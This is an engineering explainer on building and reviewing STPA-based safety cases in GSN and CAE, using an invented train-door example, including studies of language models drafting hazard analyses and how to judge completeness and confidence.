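OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) formally describes the elements an assurance case can contain and how they can connect. Software can use it as a common format for GSN and CAE. SCSC has published a mapping from GSN to SACM, and a proposed annex for SACM version 2.4 covers both notations.

| SACM element | GSN source | CAE source |
|---|---|---|
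| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Claim marked "assumed" | Assumption | None |
| Claim marked "axiomatic" | Justification | None |
| Artifact, or a reference to one | Solution | Evidence |
| Argument reasoning | Strategy | Argument |

OMG states that SACM can capture every concept in GSN, though without a one-to-one correspondence. Converting from SACM to another notation is riskier. For example, basic CAE has no way to mark an assumption, so a GSN assumption could become an ordinary claim with no support, or a note in a hexagon, outside the logical argument.

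Side-claims are at risk in the other direction. The proposed annex has no separate CAE element for them, so software that follows it could treat "The list of scenarios is complete" as one more sub-claim. SACM does have a suitable link, called metaClaim, for claims about other assertions. Selviandro gives GSN's assurance claim points as an example of its use. Whoever sets up the transfer would have to make sure the software uses metaClaim.

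The two mappings from GSN to SACM also treat contexts differently. SCSC's mapping turns an explanatory context into a claim and a document reference into an artifact reference, while the mapping in OMG's annex treats every context as an artifact. Two programs that follow different mappings could therefore produce different SACM files from the same door case.

SCSC's published translation script has two problems that could affect an STPA case:

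- In the GSN door branch, the limit on undetected sensor faults depends on both the sensor's failure rate and the monitor's performance. The two goals support it directly, with no strategy in between. If the software stores each arrow separately, the script creates two separate inferences, as though each goal supported the limit by itself. With a strategy in between, the script creates a single inference from both.
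- A goal in a pattern can be both undeveloped and uninstantiated, meaning that it lacks support and still has a blank to fill in. The script handles each condition separately but has no rule for the combination, so the goal arrives with neither mark.

Wei and colleagues found that the tools they examined supported an outdated version of SACM, which differed significantly from the 2018 version that replaced it. Tools may have improved since then, but a team should still test a transfer on a small branch of the argument. It can count the assumptions, side-claims and unfinished goals before and after the transfer, and check that goals that jointly supported a claim still do so jointly.

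### What is known about readers

There seems to be no published controlled comparison of how well readers understand GSN and CAE. The nearest study is in Selviandro's thesis, which compared GSN with a new visual notation for SACM by measuring how accurately and quickly two groups of participants built assurance cases. Selviandro concluded that experienced users found the SACM notation more intuitive than an existing one. OMG adopted the new notation in version 2.1 of the SACM standard.

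Selviandro designed one of the two notations in the experiment and did not test CAE. Building a safety case is also a different skill from finding gaps in someone else's. A more useful experiment would give one group of reviewers the door case in GSN and another group the same case in CAE, with the same steps left unsupported, and count the gaps each group found. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that side-claims help reviewers rests on reasoning and examples.

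The choice between the two notations may make little difference. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that safety case practice can improve substantially without additional notations or tools. It attributes some weak cases to teams that treat the work as paperwork, often after the design is finished. Such a team could fill in side-claims in Claims-Arguments-Evidence just as carelessly as strategies in Goal Structuring Notation.

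### Rules for choosing

The choice depends first on what the regulator or auditor expects. If they expect GSN, as BlackBerry QNX's auditors did, the team should use it. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts GSN and claim trees, which it regards as a simplified form of GSN, and says that cases using other approaches are not necessarily inferior. If the assessor is still unknown, GSN is the safer choice because more people are likely to know it. *LLMs as Judges* describes it as the most used graphical notation. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed 51 studies of security cases and found that 27 suggested GSN and nine suggested CAE.

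The next factor is the team's existing tools. A team that already keeps its STPA in software that can produce GSN has little reason to move to CAE just to get side-claims, because it can add a goal or away goal at each step to explain why the sub-goals are enough. A team with a well-maintained CAE case has equally little reason to switch to GSN, since it can name its STPA lists in the argument nodes.

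If neither the assessor nor the tools determine the choice, it should depend on how novel the system is. Engineers have long experience of moving from a simulator to a real train with conventional train doors, and they know what tends to go wrong. CAE with blocks is the better choice for a system with no such history, because every step of that kind is open to doubt and CAE with blocks requires the writer to justify each one.

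A manufacturer with a dozen similar door designs benefits more from GSN's templates and modules. If the doors also use a new kind of controller, the team can write the case in GSN but draft the controller's branch in CAE first, then turn each side-claim into a GSN goal.

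## Generating the case from a model and keeping it up to date

A safety case in either notation describes one version of a system, so it needs updating when the system changes. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, point out that a case would need updating even if the design stayed the same, because it is usually written before the system enters service and relies on predictions of how equipment and people will behave. One of their examples is a buzzer in UK train cabs that sounds when the driver passes a signal at danger. The original case assumes that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though the train is unchanged.

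Hand-drawn cases go stale mainly because nobody can find everything that a change affects. According to *LLMs as Judges*, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that applying STPA to a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. An engineer who rewords one UCA in a spreadsheet has to remember which boxes in which drawings still have the old wording.

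### Identifiers and links

Software can find those boxes only if every STPA entry, from losses to mitigations, has an identifier that the team never reuses, and every claim has a stored link to the entry it covers. If a goal only mentions "UCA1" in its text, it will refer to the wrong UCA once someone inserts a new one at the top of the list and renumbers the rest.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues keep the design, the STPA and the safety case in a single model, written in the graphical language SysML. Each goal and context in the model stores references to the STPA entries it concerns. Raeisdanaei and colleagues instead write STPA entries as Python objects, so that a hazard object refers to its losses. A team can then use ordinary version control to see who changed an entry and when.

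Two more kinds of link matter once the system changes. One joins each STPA entry to the part of the design it concerns, so an engineer can look up every loss scenario involving the obstruction sensor. The other joins each test report to the version of the hardware or software the team tested.

### From the STPA to a draft case

With these links in place, a short program can draft the case. Ahlbrecht and colleagues' algorithm takes a summary of the STPA, with all its entries and links, and builds the six-level GSN pattern from it:

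```
create the goal for losses and the goal for hazards, and connect them
for each control action:
    create its goal and connect it to the level above
    for each UCA of that control action:
        create its goal and connect it to the level above
        for each loss scenario of that UCA:
            create its goal and connect it to the level above
            for each mitigation of that scenario:
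                create its goal and connect it to the level above
```

At levels 1 to 5, "create its goal" also means creating the accompanying strategy, context, assumptions and justifications. The program finishes each branch, down to its last mitigation, before starting the next.

Before creating an element, the program should check whether it already exists and, if so, only add a connection. A mitigation that addresses two scenarios then appears once, with two arrows leading to it. The program creates no goals about whether the mitigation is enough to stop each scenario, although it may be enough for one and not the other.

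The loops also reach loss scenarios only through UCAs, so, like the pattern, they miss scenarios in which a correct command has no effect. The published algorithm creates and connects elements but never deletes any, so if a redesign removes a UCA, its goal stays in the case until someone notices. A team that wants to rerun the program after each change should add a step that compares the case with the current lists.

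Older tools such as AdvoCATE and OpenCERT also automate parts of building and maintaining a case, but Ahlbrecht and colleagues say these tools focus on traditional safety analyses and do not cover STPA. Their own software runs inside Cameo Systems Modeler, a commercial modelling tool, and would be hard to move to another.

### The missing collision warning

Ahlbrecht and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on their collision warning system. Its main control action is the advisory, a message to the pilot about dangerous traffic. The analysts found three ways the advisory can be unsafe, including when the system gives no advisory while the aircraft is on a collision course.

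In one loss scenario for this UCA, the pilot has selected the wrong operating mode because he misunderstands how the system works. The mitigation is mode feedback. With the wording simplified, the generated branch looks like this:

```
The system is free of unacceptable risks leading to losses
  The hazards are mitigated
    The advisory is not unsafe
      The system does not fail to give an advisory on a collision course
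        The wrong-mode scenario is mitigated
          Mode feedback is implemented and verified  (undeveloped)
```

The branch stops at an undeveloped goal because the example contains no evidence that anyone has built or tested the feedback. Such evidence would still leave a gap if the feedback displays only the name of the current mode. The name would help a pilot who pressed the wrong button, but it would reassure a pilot who wrongly believes that this mode includes advisories. The display would have to show that the system is not giving advisories, and the team would need to test it with pilots who hold the mistaken belief.

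### What the automatic checks find

Because the case is data, software can search it for unfinished work. Ahlbrecht and colleagues propose these checks:

| The software looks for | Problem it finds | Problem it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions without a justification | Nobody has planned any work to support the assumption | The planned work is too weak |
| Justifications not yet executed | A planned review has not taken place | The reviewers overlooked something |
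| Goals or contexts without STPA references | The analysts skipped a step or forgot a link | The list has some entries but lacks others |
| Undeveloped goals | The branch stops before it reaches evidence | The evidence does not support the goal |
| Elements without connections | An element is not part of the argument | An element supports the wrong goal |

In the mode feedback branch, the tool highlights the undeveloped goal. It also shows that nobody has yet accepted or carried out the planned support for one assumption. It does not warn about the pilot who misreads the display.

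The tool can also count elements over time. In the demonstration, the engineers first judged that the planned activities would be enough to support 12 assumptions. They then carried out eight activities, leaving at least four. One of these was a review of whether the analysts had found every loss scenario for the missing advisory.

Counts for each level of the case are more informative. The example has far fewer goals for UCAs than for control actions. Since most control actions can be unsafe in at least one way, this suggests that the analysts had not yet examined all of them. Ahlbrecht and colleagues confirm that the example is incomplete.

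These figures are useful for planning work but are a poor measure of safety. Completing eight of 12 activities does not make the system two-thirds safe, because one of the remaining four could reveal a fatal flaw. A team could also improve the ratio by deleting a difficult assumption.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automatically generating or evaluating a case may create false confidence. The danger grows with the size of the case, because people then rely more on the software. Someone has to make sure that the checks are sufficient and that nobody has tampered with them, and the tool might need formal qualification if the system is safety-critical. Their simplified example shows that the approach can work, but it does not measure how much time the tool saves or how many real errors the checks find.

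### Replacing the door sensor

Links are most valuable when something changes. Ahlbrecht and colleagues leave an automatic analysis of how a change affects the whole case to future work, but Kelly and McDermid describe a process that a team can follow with simpler tools. It has two phases, damage and recovery:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the case, such as a new regulation, a design change or an unexpected failure in service.
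2. Identify which goals, contexts or solutions it challenges directly.
3. Follow the arrows to find everything else it could affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Repair it from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

In step 3, a challenge to a solution or goal casts doubt on the goals above it and on its links to the elements below and beside it. A challenge to a context casts doubt on everything in the branch beneath. These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify every potential effect that the arrows show, and an engineer then decides which are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no effect" decision, because a wrong one can hide the consequences of a change.

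Suppose the train operator replaces the door's obstruction sensor with a new infrared model. This example is invented, as are the documents in the GSN branch for the door. The team can grade the change's effect on each piece of evidence as none, review, retest or invalid, using the four grades from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

| Evidence or list in the GSN branch | What the new sensor changes | Grade |
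|---|---|---|
| Sn3: sensor reliability report | The report covers only the old model | Invalid |
| Sn4: fault injection report | The new sensor may fail in ways that the monitor has never met | Retest |
| C5: list of loss scenarios | Bright sunlight or dark clothing may hide a person from the sensor | Retest (repeat step 4 of STPA) |
| Sn5: simulator tests of the response to a reported fault | The fault signal may have a different format | Review |
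| Sn2: release record | The new sensor may need new software on the train | Review |
| Sn1: simulator tests of Req1a | Nothing, if the software and its inputs stay the same | None |

The arrows lead from Sn3 and Sn4 to the claims about the sensor's failure rate (G23) and the monitor (G24), then to the limit on undetected faults (G17), the claim for UCA1 (G12), the claim for H1 and finally the top claim. The team also has to reopen G19, the claim that the list of scenarios is complete. If the review of Sn2 shows that the train needs new software, the "none" in the last row no longer holds, and the team has to repeat both sets of simulator tests.

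The link from the sensor to the STPA matters here too, because the close command also depends on the sensor, and the goals for that command's UCAs are in another branch. An engineer who starts from UCA1 and only follows arrows upward will miss those goals.

Suppose the new supplier has run 200 sensors for six months without a failure. Those 100 sensor-years support a failure rate below 0.03 per year with 95% confidence, but the limit in Req2 is 0.01. Even if the monitor still misses at most one fault in ten, the upper bound on the rate of undetected faults rises to 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 per year, three times the limit in G17.

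Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team can change the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The simplest repair is to gather more evidence. Another year without a failure among the same 200 sensors would bring the total to 300 sensor-years. If the operator can't wait, the engineers could improve the monitor until it misses at most one fault in 30, because 0.03 ÷ 30 = 0.001. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the improved monitor would have to catch 89 introduced faults in a row instead of 29. Changing the monitor also reopens Sn5, so the team would have to repeat the process for its own repair.

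A case can be built to limit some of this damage. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's safety system must respond in under 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response was 2.4 seconds. When engineers find a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests can still support the claim because they leave a wide margin, although the argument is weaker. The door branch has no margin, because its two limits multiply to exactly the 0.001 that G17 allows, and no second source of evidence, because each limit rests on a single report.

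The arrows in a GSN diagram do not show every effect of a change. If the company's fault tree uses failure rates from its FMEA, the new sensor changes both documents, but GSN does not record that one depends on the other. Kelly and McDermid advise resolving such dependencies before using the diagram to assess a change.

Several research groups have tried to automate this work. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one method that marks each element for reuse, rechecking or revision, and another that needs manual inspection to remove false alarms. Language models can look for effects that nobody recorded as links. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), a model found 85.7% of the requirements that a change affected while selecting only 3.0% of all requirements for inspection. This saves a lot of reading, but the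 model missed one affected requirement in seven. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports that language models have so far been effective on safety cases only for tightly constrained updates, such as replacing one argument pattern with another. For now, a team should use a model to add to the list of items it finds through links, not to shorten that list.

### Language models as drafters

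The generation algorithm needs a finished STPA, and writing the lists takes most of the effort. Researchers have therefore tried to draft them with language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise early studies with GPT-4, in which about half or less of the output was correct.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave the later GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, lists of losses and hazards, and a few examples, all from the STPA handbook. They asked it for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the UCAs (78%) as correct and useful, six as correct but useless, and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

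The figure for scenarios is hard to trust. The diagram showed aircraft brakes, but the list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The raters still accepted all 22 as correct and useful. The trial also did not measure how many UCAs or scenarios GPT-4o missed.

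Wrong links are a particular problem if a program builds the case from them. One of the drafted UCAs, a failure to engage the automatic brakes, is linked to the hazard that aircraft fly too close to each other. A program that arranges goals by hazard would put this UCA in the wrong branch. In a separate test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses, GPT-4o found every link in the handbook and proposed some others. At least one of these looks right. It connects a bystander's exposure to radiation with the loss that covers injury to bystanders, a link the handbook omits.

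*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to keep the model from skipping any type of UCA. The program creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model has to fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies. But the model also drafts the control structure, and if it omits a command there, the program creates no slots for that command.

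Five language models generated unsafe control actions for an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The counts don't measure quality, so the longer list could be more thorough or just more repetitive. DeepSeek-V3 returned incomplete answers for eight slots, which the program recorded as "not applicable". An engineer can trace this in the program's log, but someone who reads only the finished table could mistake a technical fault for a judgement that there is no danger.

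Querying a model several times also reduces omissions. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) had models list the sensors, actuators and other control components in 100 patents, which is a first step towards building a control structure. One query found 65.6% of the components on average, and the combined answers to four differently worded queries found 92.1%. If each query had missed components at random, four would have found about 98.6% (1 − 0.344⁴). The queries therefore tended to miss the same components, and further queries would probably help less and less.

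There is less evidence on using language models to draft the safety case itself. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* compared 217 cases drafted by GPT-4o with seven written by people. GPT-4o's elements matched 75% to 99% of the human-written ones, but its connections between elements scored 0.18 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The match between elements is weak evidence, because the matching method has no minimum similarity and the average similarity between texts was very low. A team with a well-linked STPA has no reason to use a language model to predict the connections, since the generation algorithm can copy them from the STPA.

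GPT-4o is well behind current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a team would see today. Tetteh and colleagues had models run STPA on the drafting tool itself and checked the results for eight safety rules, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. GPT-4o and its smaller version together produced three of the eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced all of them.

Even as LLMs improve, it is still unclear whether a team with one produces a better analysis than a team without one. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA and found that eight included a test of efficacy, but none had demonstrated it. Six works tested whether an LLM could reproduce human-written arguments or defeaters from published papers, which the LLM might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman also argue that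 supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They suggest comparing LLMs with engineers who have good patterns and checklists, a comparison that none of the drafting trials above makes.

The order of work may matter as much as the model. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their effort checking its contents and too little looking for omissions. He estimates that checking takes 60–70% of their effort and looking for omissions 30–40%, but the paper is theoretical and no experiment supports these figures. One remedy he proposes is for engineers to write their own analysis first and then ask the model to look for gaps.

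Viger describes a small trial that gives this some support. Eight practitioners used a model to suggest defeaters for their safety cases. They added about 32% of the suggestions and found them especially useful as a check after a first pass. Viger also notes that a false defeater makes engineers too cautious. A false "not applicable" in a table of UCAs makes them too confident, so engineers who review a model's draft should check the "not applicable" entries first.

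## Judging whether the case is complete and well supported

Software can check a safety case for missing links and unfinished goals, but a person has to judge whether the STPA lists are complete and whether each claim has strong enough evidence. A reviewer should usually start with the lists, because one missing hazard can undermine the case even if every test report is excellent.

### Evidence that a list is complete

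The safety case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include one for hazard analysis. They wrote it for autonomous systems, but its six claims suit almost any analysis. Three concern what goes into the analysis:

- The criteria for judging risk are adequate.
- The process is appropriate.
- The people doing the work are suitably qualified and experienced.

The other three are that the results include all relevant hazards and accident scenarios, all credible causes, and all potential controls.

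The claims about inputs are easier to support, because a team can document its approved risk matrix, the origin of its method and its members' qualifications. But qualified people can follow a good method and still miss something, so a reviewer should not accept evidence about inputs in place of evidence about outputs. For outputs, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports from operation. They accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate, and ask the team to show that it has used all reasonable means.

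The word "credible" lets a team leave out causes that are possible but very unlikely, provided it justifies the omission. The finished case normally does not record dismissed scenarios, so the reviewer should ask for a list of them.

The template has no separate claims for the control structure, the UCAs, or whether the mitigations are sufficient. The table below covers the six kinds of completeness claim in a case built on STPA. The challenges are invented, and each would cast doubt on its claim until the team answered it.

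| What must be complete | Evidence that can support the claim | A challenge for the train door |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Agreement from passengers, drivers, station staff and the regulator; outcomes in accident records | A departing train drags a passenger whose coat is caught |
| Hazards | A second method of analysis; incident reports from similar trains | The train starts moving while a door is already open |
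| Control structure | A second team's diagram, drawn from the real train and its operating rules | A guard can open one door with a key, bypassing the controller |
| UCAs | A check that every command has a verdict in every state of the process model | The controller opens the doors on the side away from the platform |
| Loss scenarios | Maintenance records; an FMEA for failed parts; an independent repeat of step 4 | A cleaning product leaves a film on the sensor |
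| Mitigations | Tests that reproduce the scenario; another round of STPA on the design with its mitigations | The sensor and its monitor share a power supply |

Software can do much of the completeness checking for UCAs. The door controller has four commands and its process model has 324 states, which makes 1,296 combinations. For each one, analysts must decide whether giving the command is dangerous and whether withholding it is, so a complete table has 2,592 verdicts. A program can find any missing verdicts, but it cannot find a variable missing from the process model. This model records the train's position at the platform but not which side the platform is on, so no row in the table would prompt anyone to consider the doors opening on the wrong side.

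**Independent repeat analyses** let a reviewer estimate how many loss scenarios are still missing. Suppose two teams analyse the door separately. One finds 40 loss scenarios, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, so together they have found 47. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the scenarios that exist, the total is 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50, and about three are still missing. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

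If some scenarios are hard for everyone to think of, both teams will miss the same ones and the estimate will be too optimistic. This happened when Chen and Fleming queried language models several times about the same patents. Two teams that start from the same control structure will also share its omissions, so the second team should draw its own.

**Comparison with incident records** tests a list of scenarios against events the analysts did not know about. Suppose a reviewer collects 29 incidents in which a door closed on someone, all from operators whose records the analysts never saw, and finds a matching scenario for each. If the list covered only 90% of such incidents, the chance of all 29 matching would be about 5%. Someone other than the analysts should judge the matches, since a vague entry such as "sensor misses person" can match almost anything.

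This test takes little effort where good records exist, but it provides little evidence about rare causes. A cause of one incident in a thousand will probably not appear among 29 incidents, even if it is the one that kills people. The records also come from older doors, which may have failed in different ways.

A second analysis method is most useful when it approaches the system differently from STPA. An FMEA examines the door part by part, so it can reveal a component that the STPA team never considered. It is a weaker check if the same engineers do both analyses from the same drawings. The minutes of a structured review should record what the reviewers examined and what they changed, because reviewers can approve 60 scenarios in an hour by spending only a minute on each.

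### What is known about STPA's coverage and cost

The weight that "we followed STPA" deserves depends on how much STPA usually finds. The best-known claims about this come from people who developed or use the method, including Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani report a similar claim, that STPA finds more loss scenarios at the concept stage, but they give no numbers.

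A method that finds more scenarios than another may still miss some. Suppose STPA produces 120 scenarios for a system and a fault tree produces 60, all of them among the 120. STPA has clearly done better, but the comparison does not show how many scenarios both methods missed. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 120 × 60 ÷ 60 = 120, which suggests that nothing is missing. That estimate is reliable only if the two analyses were independent, and two analyses of the same design description rarely are.

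In a more convincing experiment, the organisers would choose a system that has had an accident, hide the cause from the analysts by giving them only documents written before the accident, and check whether the cause appears on their list. When someone reports that STPA outperformed another method, a reviewer should ask whether different people did the two analyses, how long each took and who decided which scenarios counted.

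Few published studies measure how closely human STPA teams agree. This is a serious gap, because if two competent teams would produce quite different lists, either list is only a sample of what could go wrong. Five language models that followed one procedure produced lists of very different lengths, which is a warning that human teams' lists may differ too.

Claims about cost also vary widely. Leveson's lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* describes analysis based on systems theory as "orders of magnitude less expensive" than traditional approaches. Google's pilot of STPA took two engineers five months, working part-time. If part-time means half-time, that is about five months of one person's work. At a saving of two orders of magnitude, a traditional analysis of the same system would take one person more than 40 years. That may be true of some very large projects,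 but it is not a sound basis for budgeting a team's first STPA.

Another reason to ask about hours is that an analysis done in far less time than others of similar size may have stopped early. Unlike completeness, the time spent is easy to check.

### Defeaters and how far they reach

A reviewer who finds a possible gap should record it in the case as a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, such as a video of the door closing on a passenger. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the support is good enough, such as finding that the people who reviewed the list of scenarios also wrote it. The claim may still be true, but the review is now weak evidence for it.

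Their hazard analysis template comes with ten common doubts and possible responses. These five apply to nearly any STPA:

| Doubt | Suggested responses |
|---|---|
| Completeness is difficult to justify | Involve people with a broad range of expertise at every stage; use simulations to extend the results |
| Hazards may vary with where the system operates | Review the analysis before each move to a new environment; limit use there |
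| Causes are difficult to identify | Use simulations; bring in specialists in the technology |
| Controls introduce new failures | Review every control for secondary failures |
| No feasible control exists | Redesign the system fundamentally; limit its use; consider whether the risk is tolerable |

Most of these responses reduce a doubt without removing it. For example, involving more experts makes an omission less likely, but the reviewer still has to decide how many are enough.

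*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives a strict rule for how an open defeater affects the rest of the case. A parent claim counts as true only if all its sub-claims and its side-claim count as true. If a claim has an uninvestigated defeater, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported, though they may still be true.

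For the door, suppose the team has closed the gaps in the CAE branch. It has written the missing software requirement and supported C10, the claim about the other causes of H1. A review of the scenario list now supports W2, the side-claim that nothing else causes UCA1. Then a depot reports that a door closed on the strap of a passenger's bag although the sensor was working. The reviewer attaches defeater D1 to W2:

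```
The door is safe on this metro line.                       unsupported
  The design prevents L2.                                  unsupported
    C1   H1 is below 0.005 per door per year.              unsupported
      C2   UCA1 is below 0.001 per door per year.          unsupported
        W2   The list of causes of UCA1 is complete.       unsupported
          D1   A working sensor can miss a bag strap.      open
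        C3   No missing software rule causes UCA1.         supported
        C6   Undetected sensor faults are below the limit. supported
      C10  All other listed causes are below the limit.    supported
```

A single report from a depot has removed the support for the top claim. Improving C3, C6 or C10 will not restore that support, so someone has to deal with D1.

The team first answers D1 with another defeater, D2: "A strap is not a person. If its owner is standing clear of the doorway, H1 has not occurred." D2 is correct given the wording of H1, so it refutes D1, and all the claims up to the top one regain their support.

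The reviewer then asks what happens when the train leaves with the strap in the door and the passenger still wearing the bag. She attaches D3 to the side-claim that the list of losses is complete: "A departing train can drag a passenger whose strap or coat is caught." Nobody can refute D3, because the list still omits this outcome. The top claim is unsupported again, although the claims for L2, H1 and UCA1 keep their support. The team has to add the loss, add a hazard such as "The train moves while a door is holding something attached to a person", and repeat the analysis from there. A reviewer who stopped after accepting D2 would have missed the worst outcome in the example.

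D3 is a sustained defeater, meaning that investigation has shown it to be right. Once the team has changed the case and the design, it can mark D3 as addressed and keep it as a comment, with a note on what changed, so that later reviewers don't have to rediscover the problem.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby let doubt spread only upwards. They mention the view that it should also spread downwards, because a mistake near the top can mean that everything below supports the wrong claim. D3 shows why a reviewer should look in both directions, because the hazards, UCAs and scenarios all came from an incomplete list of losses.

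Two of their other rules can make a case look better than it is. One is that an assumption counts as true if the team has labelled it as an assumption and justified it. The team could therefore restore the top claim without new evidence by relabelling W2 as an assumption and adding a short justification. The other is that their software treats every reasoning step as sound until someone challenges it, so a case that nobody has examined can look the same as one that has survived a hard review. A reviewer should therefore read all the assumptions and ask how many defeaters people have raised, who raised them and how many turned out to be right.

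The team can also accept a defeater as a residual risk if it is insignificant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, warn that individually minor risks may be too large together, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. The same applies to loss scenarios, so a team that has dismissed 40 as too unlikely to matter has to judge their combined risk.

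A doubt about completeness usually needs more than one response. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins works through a case for an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. To answer the challenge that the log may be incomplete, the developer argues that the team looked for hazards thoroughly and adds a scheme for users to report new ones. Experience with earlier pumps also shows that the log missed allergic reactions to the pump's materials, so the developer adds that hazard to the log and writes a new goal for it. The reporting scheme matters most if the argument about thoroughness turns out to be wrong. For the door, a similar scheme would require depots to report every trapped strap, even when nobody is hurt.

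### The arithmetic of many small doubts

Claims that survive review still carry some doubt, and it adds up. Take the hypothetical system with 60 claims about loss scenarios, and suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in each. Her confidence that all 60 are true depends on how the doubts are related:

```
Doubts independent:       0.99^60         = 0.55
Doubts never overlap:     1 - 60 x 0.01   = 0.40
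Doubts overlap entirely:                    0.99
```

If the claims are independent, she should be about 55% confident in the whole set. If she doesn't know how they are related, she is guaranteed only 40%, which would be the correct figure if no two claims could be false at once. At the other extreme, if a single mistake would make all the claims false together, her confidence in the set would be 99%, the same as in each claim.

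Completeness claims are usually harder to support, so 95% confidence in each may be more realistic. If five such claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Without independence, it is still at least 75%. When the 60 scenario claims are included, also treated as independent, the probability that every claim is true falls to about 42%.

To be 95% confident in all 60 scenario claims, the reviewer would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Few people can reliably judge whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure that a scenario will not occur, yet the overall confidence depends heavily on that difference.

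Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both multiplying confidences and adding doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the resulting confidence is always low in a large case and hardly depends on the argument. The first step in their new method is to ask why a claim has several sub-claims. They illustrate the formulas with three sub-claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The door examples are invented.

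| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Result | Where it might apply to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | Add the doubts | 55% | Three claims that may share causes of error |
| All needed, and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% | Three unrelated requirements |
| Each depends on the one before (cumulative) | Multiply, using the confidence in each claim given the earlier ones | 76% | The monitor reports a fault, the controller reacts, the door reopens |
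| Each covers a separate part of the concern (partitioned) | Average, weighted by the size of each part | 86.5% | One claim per hazard |
| One covers everything the others cover (containment) | Take the highest | 90% | A second review that repeats part of the first |
| Each is a different way of checking the same thing (diversity) | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% | STPA and incident records as support for one list |

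The cumulative row uses 89% and 95% for the later two claims, and the partitioned row weights the three parts at 50%, 30% and 20%. With nearly the same inputs, the calculated confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7%. Anyone who reports a confidence figure for a safety case therefore has to say which calculation produced it, and a reviewer should check the choice of calculation before the inputs.

The partitioned calculation needs particular care because Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to arguments split by hazard, the most important split in a case built on STPA. In their example, hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards together, for 10%. Confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, and multiplying it by the 99% confidence in the side-claim gives 89.6%.

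The 89.6% average describes how well the system deals with one dangerous situation, chosen according to the weights. It cannot be the probability that all three claims are true, because that is never higher than the probability of the least likely claim, which here is 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly separate this measure from the logical question of whether every sub-claim is true, and they require a sound argument before anyone calculates confidence. But a regulator who reads "89.6% confident that the system prevents its hazards" may well take it to mean all of the hazards, so a report to the regulator should also give the confidence in the weakest hazard claim.

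The diversity calculation is the most useful for completeness claims. Suppose the STPA alone would make a reviewer 80% confident that the scenario list is complete, and a comparison with incident records alone would make her 70% confident. If the two checks fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so her confidence rises to 94%.

She may be only 85% sure that the checks are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply 85% by 94%, which gives about 80%, no better than STPA alone. This is too pessimistic if independence is the only thing in doubt, because she still has the 80% from the STPA when the checks are not independent. Counting both possibilities gives 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.80, or about 92%, so the incident records are worth having.

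Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network for sub-claims that affect one another in more complicated ways. Their example concerns software tests in which the oracle that marks the results may itself be wrong. With invented probabilities, incorrect software passes the tests 33% of the time. If the team first requires the specification to be easy to test, the figure falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say the exact numbers mean little, but the exercise shows where extra work would help most. Confidence arithmetic in general is probably more useful for finding the weakest claim than for producing an overall percentage.

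### Why STPA cannot support a numerical risk claim alone

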